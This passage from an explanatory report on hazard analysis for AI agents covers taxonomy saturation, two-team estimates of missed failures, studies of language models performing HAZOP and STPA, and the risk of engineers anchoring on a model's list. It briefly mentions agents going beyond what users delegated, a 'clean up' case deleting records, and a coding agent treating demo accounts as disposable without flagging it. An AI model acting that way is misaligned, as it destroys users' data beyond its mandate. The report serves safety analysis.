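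Broad classes also make saturation easier to reach. A mode such as "agent goes beyond what the user delegated" can cover many different incidents, and a taxonomy whose only class was "something went wrong" would never need a second one. The people who wrote the definitions also judged whether the 23 incidents fitted them.

Someone reviewing a particular product needs more than saturated classes. The "clean up" failure easily fits at least one of the 12 modes, but a reviewer who knew the mode still wouldn't know that the approval box leaves out the number of records.

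The check is still useful if a team adapts it to its own work. When several sessions in a row add nothing new, the team has probably exhausted its current framing and should try another before deciding the analysis is complete. If the new framing turns up nothing that needs a new safeguard, stopping is reasonable. How long to continue also depends on what the system can do. An agent that can delete customer records calls for more sessions than one that works on scratch tables.

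A company with a history of incidents can test its analysts more directly, as in the cooling system study. The company gives them the design as it was before the incidents, without telling them what happened, and counts how many of the incidents they anticipate. If they miss four out of ten, they are probably also missing a substantial share of the failures that haven't happened yet.

### Language models as hazard analysts

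A language model seems well suited to be the second team, since it is cheap to run and isn't affected by fatigue. In *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?* (2026), Lee, Park and colleagues gave the same plant diagram and instructions to four models, including GPT-4o and a version of Gemini. They then compared the models' worksheets with one prepared by experts.

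All four models scored above 86% for similarity to the experts' worksheet, but only 19–37% of their scenarios were valid, so a worksheet can resemble an expert's even when most of its scenarios are invalid. The safeguards the models recommended were mostly procedures for people to follow. Gemini wrote the most scenarios, averaging 34 per worksheet. If 19–37% of those were valid, about 7 to 13 per worksheet were usable. The cheapest model cost about one cent per worksheet.

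Language models have also had trouble with STPA. In *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?*, Diemert and Weber (2023) asked an early version of ChatGPT 78 questions about a water heater, based on STPA's prompts for identifying unsafe commands. They found something correct and useful in 64% of the answers and something incorrect in 59%. Quality fell as they made the heater more complicated, with useful material in five of six answers about the simplest version but only 25 of 44 about the most complex one. In *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, Kaya, Bovell and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT and Gemini carry out STPA without help. Neither model built properly on its own earlier answers, a serious weakness because each step of STPA depends on the one before.

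These percentages are probably out of date, since GPT-4o is from 2024 and current models are far more capable. Better instructions may also help. In *AI-assisted HAZOP*, Fulford, Wilkinson and colleagues (2025) used worked examples and several rounds of prompts to analyse a portable water system. They had experts review the results, and they see a role for models in early hazard identification but advise caution. None of these studies checked a model's scenarios against later accidents, so even a much higher share of valid scenarios wouldn't show how many real failures the model had missed.

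Invalid scenarios also distort the two-team estimate, so someone has to check the entries before applying the formula. Suppose a model lists 40 failures, a human team lists 30, and nine are on both lists. The formula gives an estimated total of 133. If experts then reject 28 of the model's entries, none of them among the nine, the model has 12 valid entries left and the estimate falls to 40.

A more capable model wouldn't solve the problem of independence. In *The Competence Shadow* (2026), Siddique argues that engineers who read a model's analysis first tend to adopt its view of what counts as a hazard, check its entries instead of looking for missing ones, and doubt their own ideas if the model hasn't mentioned them. Siddique estimates that checking takes up 60–70% of their effort, but this is an assumption in a theoretical model, not a measurement. He does cite a field experiment with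 758 consultants, in which AI assistance lowered performance by 19 percentage points on tasks beyond the AI's abilities.

If he is right, the order of work matters a great deal, because people who have read the model's list will produce one that overlaps heavily with it, and the two-team formula will then give a very low estimate of what is missing. Siddique recommends either having people and the model work separately and combining their results afterwards, or having people finish their own analysis before asking the model for gaps. The estimate requires separate lists, because a model that has read the human list is no longer an independent team.

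A hundred runs of the same model share the same training, so they can't be treated as a hundred separate teams. They can soon stop producing new ideas while all missing the same failure. The risk is greatest when the analyst and the product use the same model. A coding agent that wrongly treats demo accounts as disposable is unlikely to list deleting them as a hazard when asked to review its own design.
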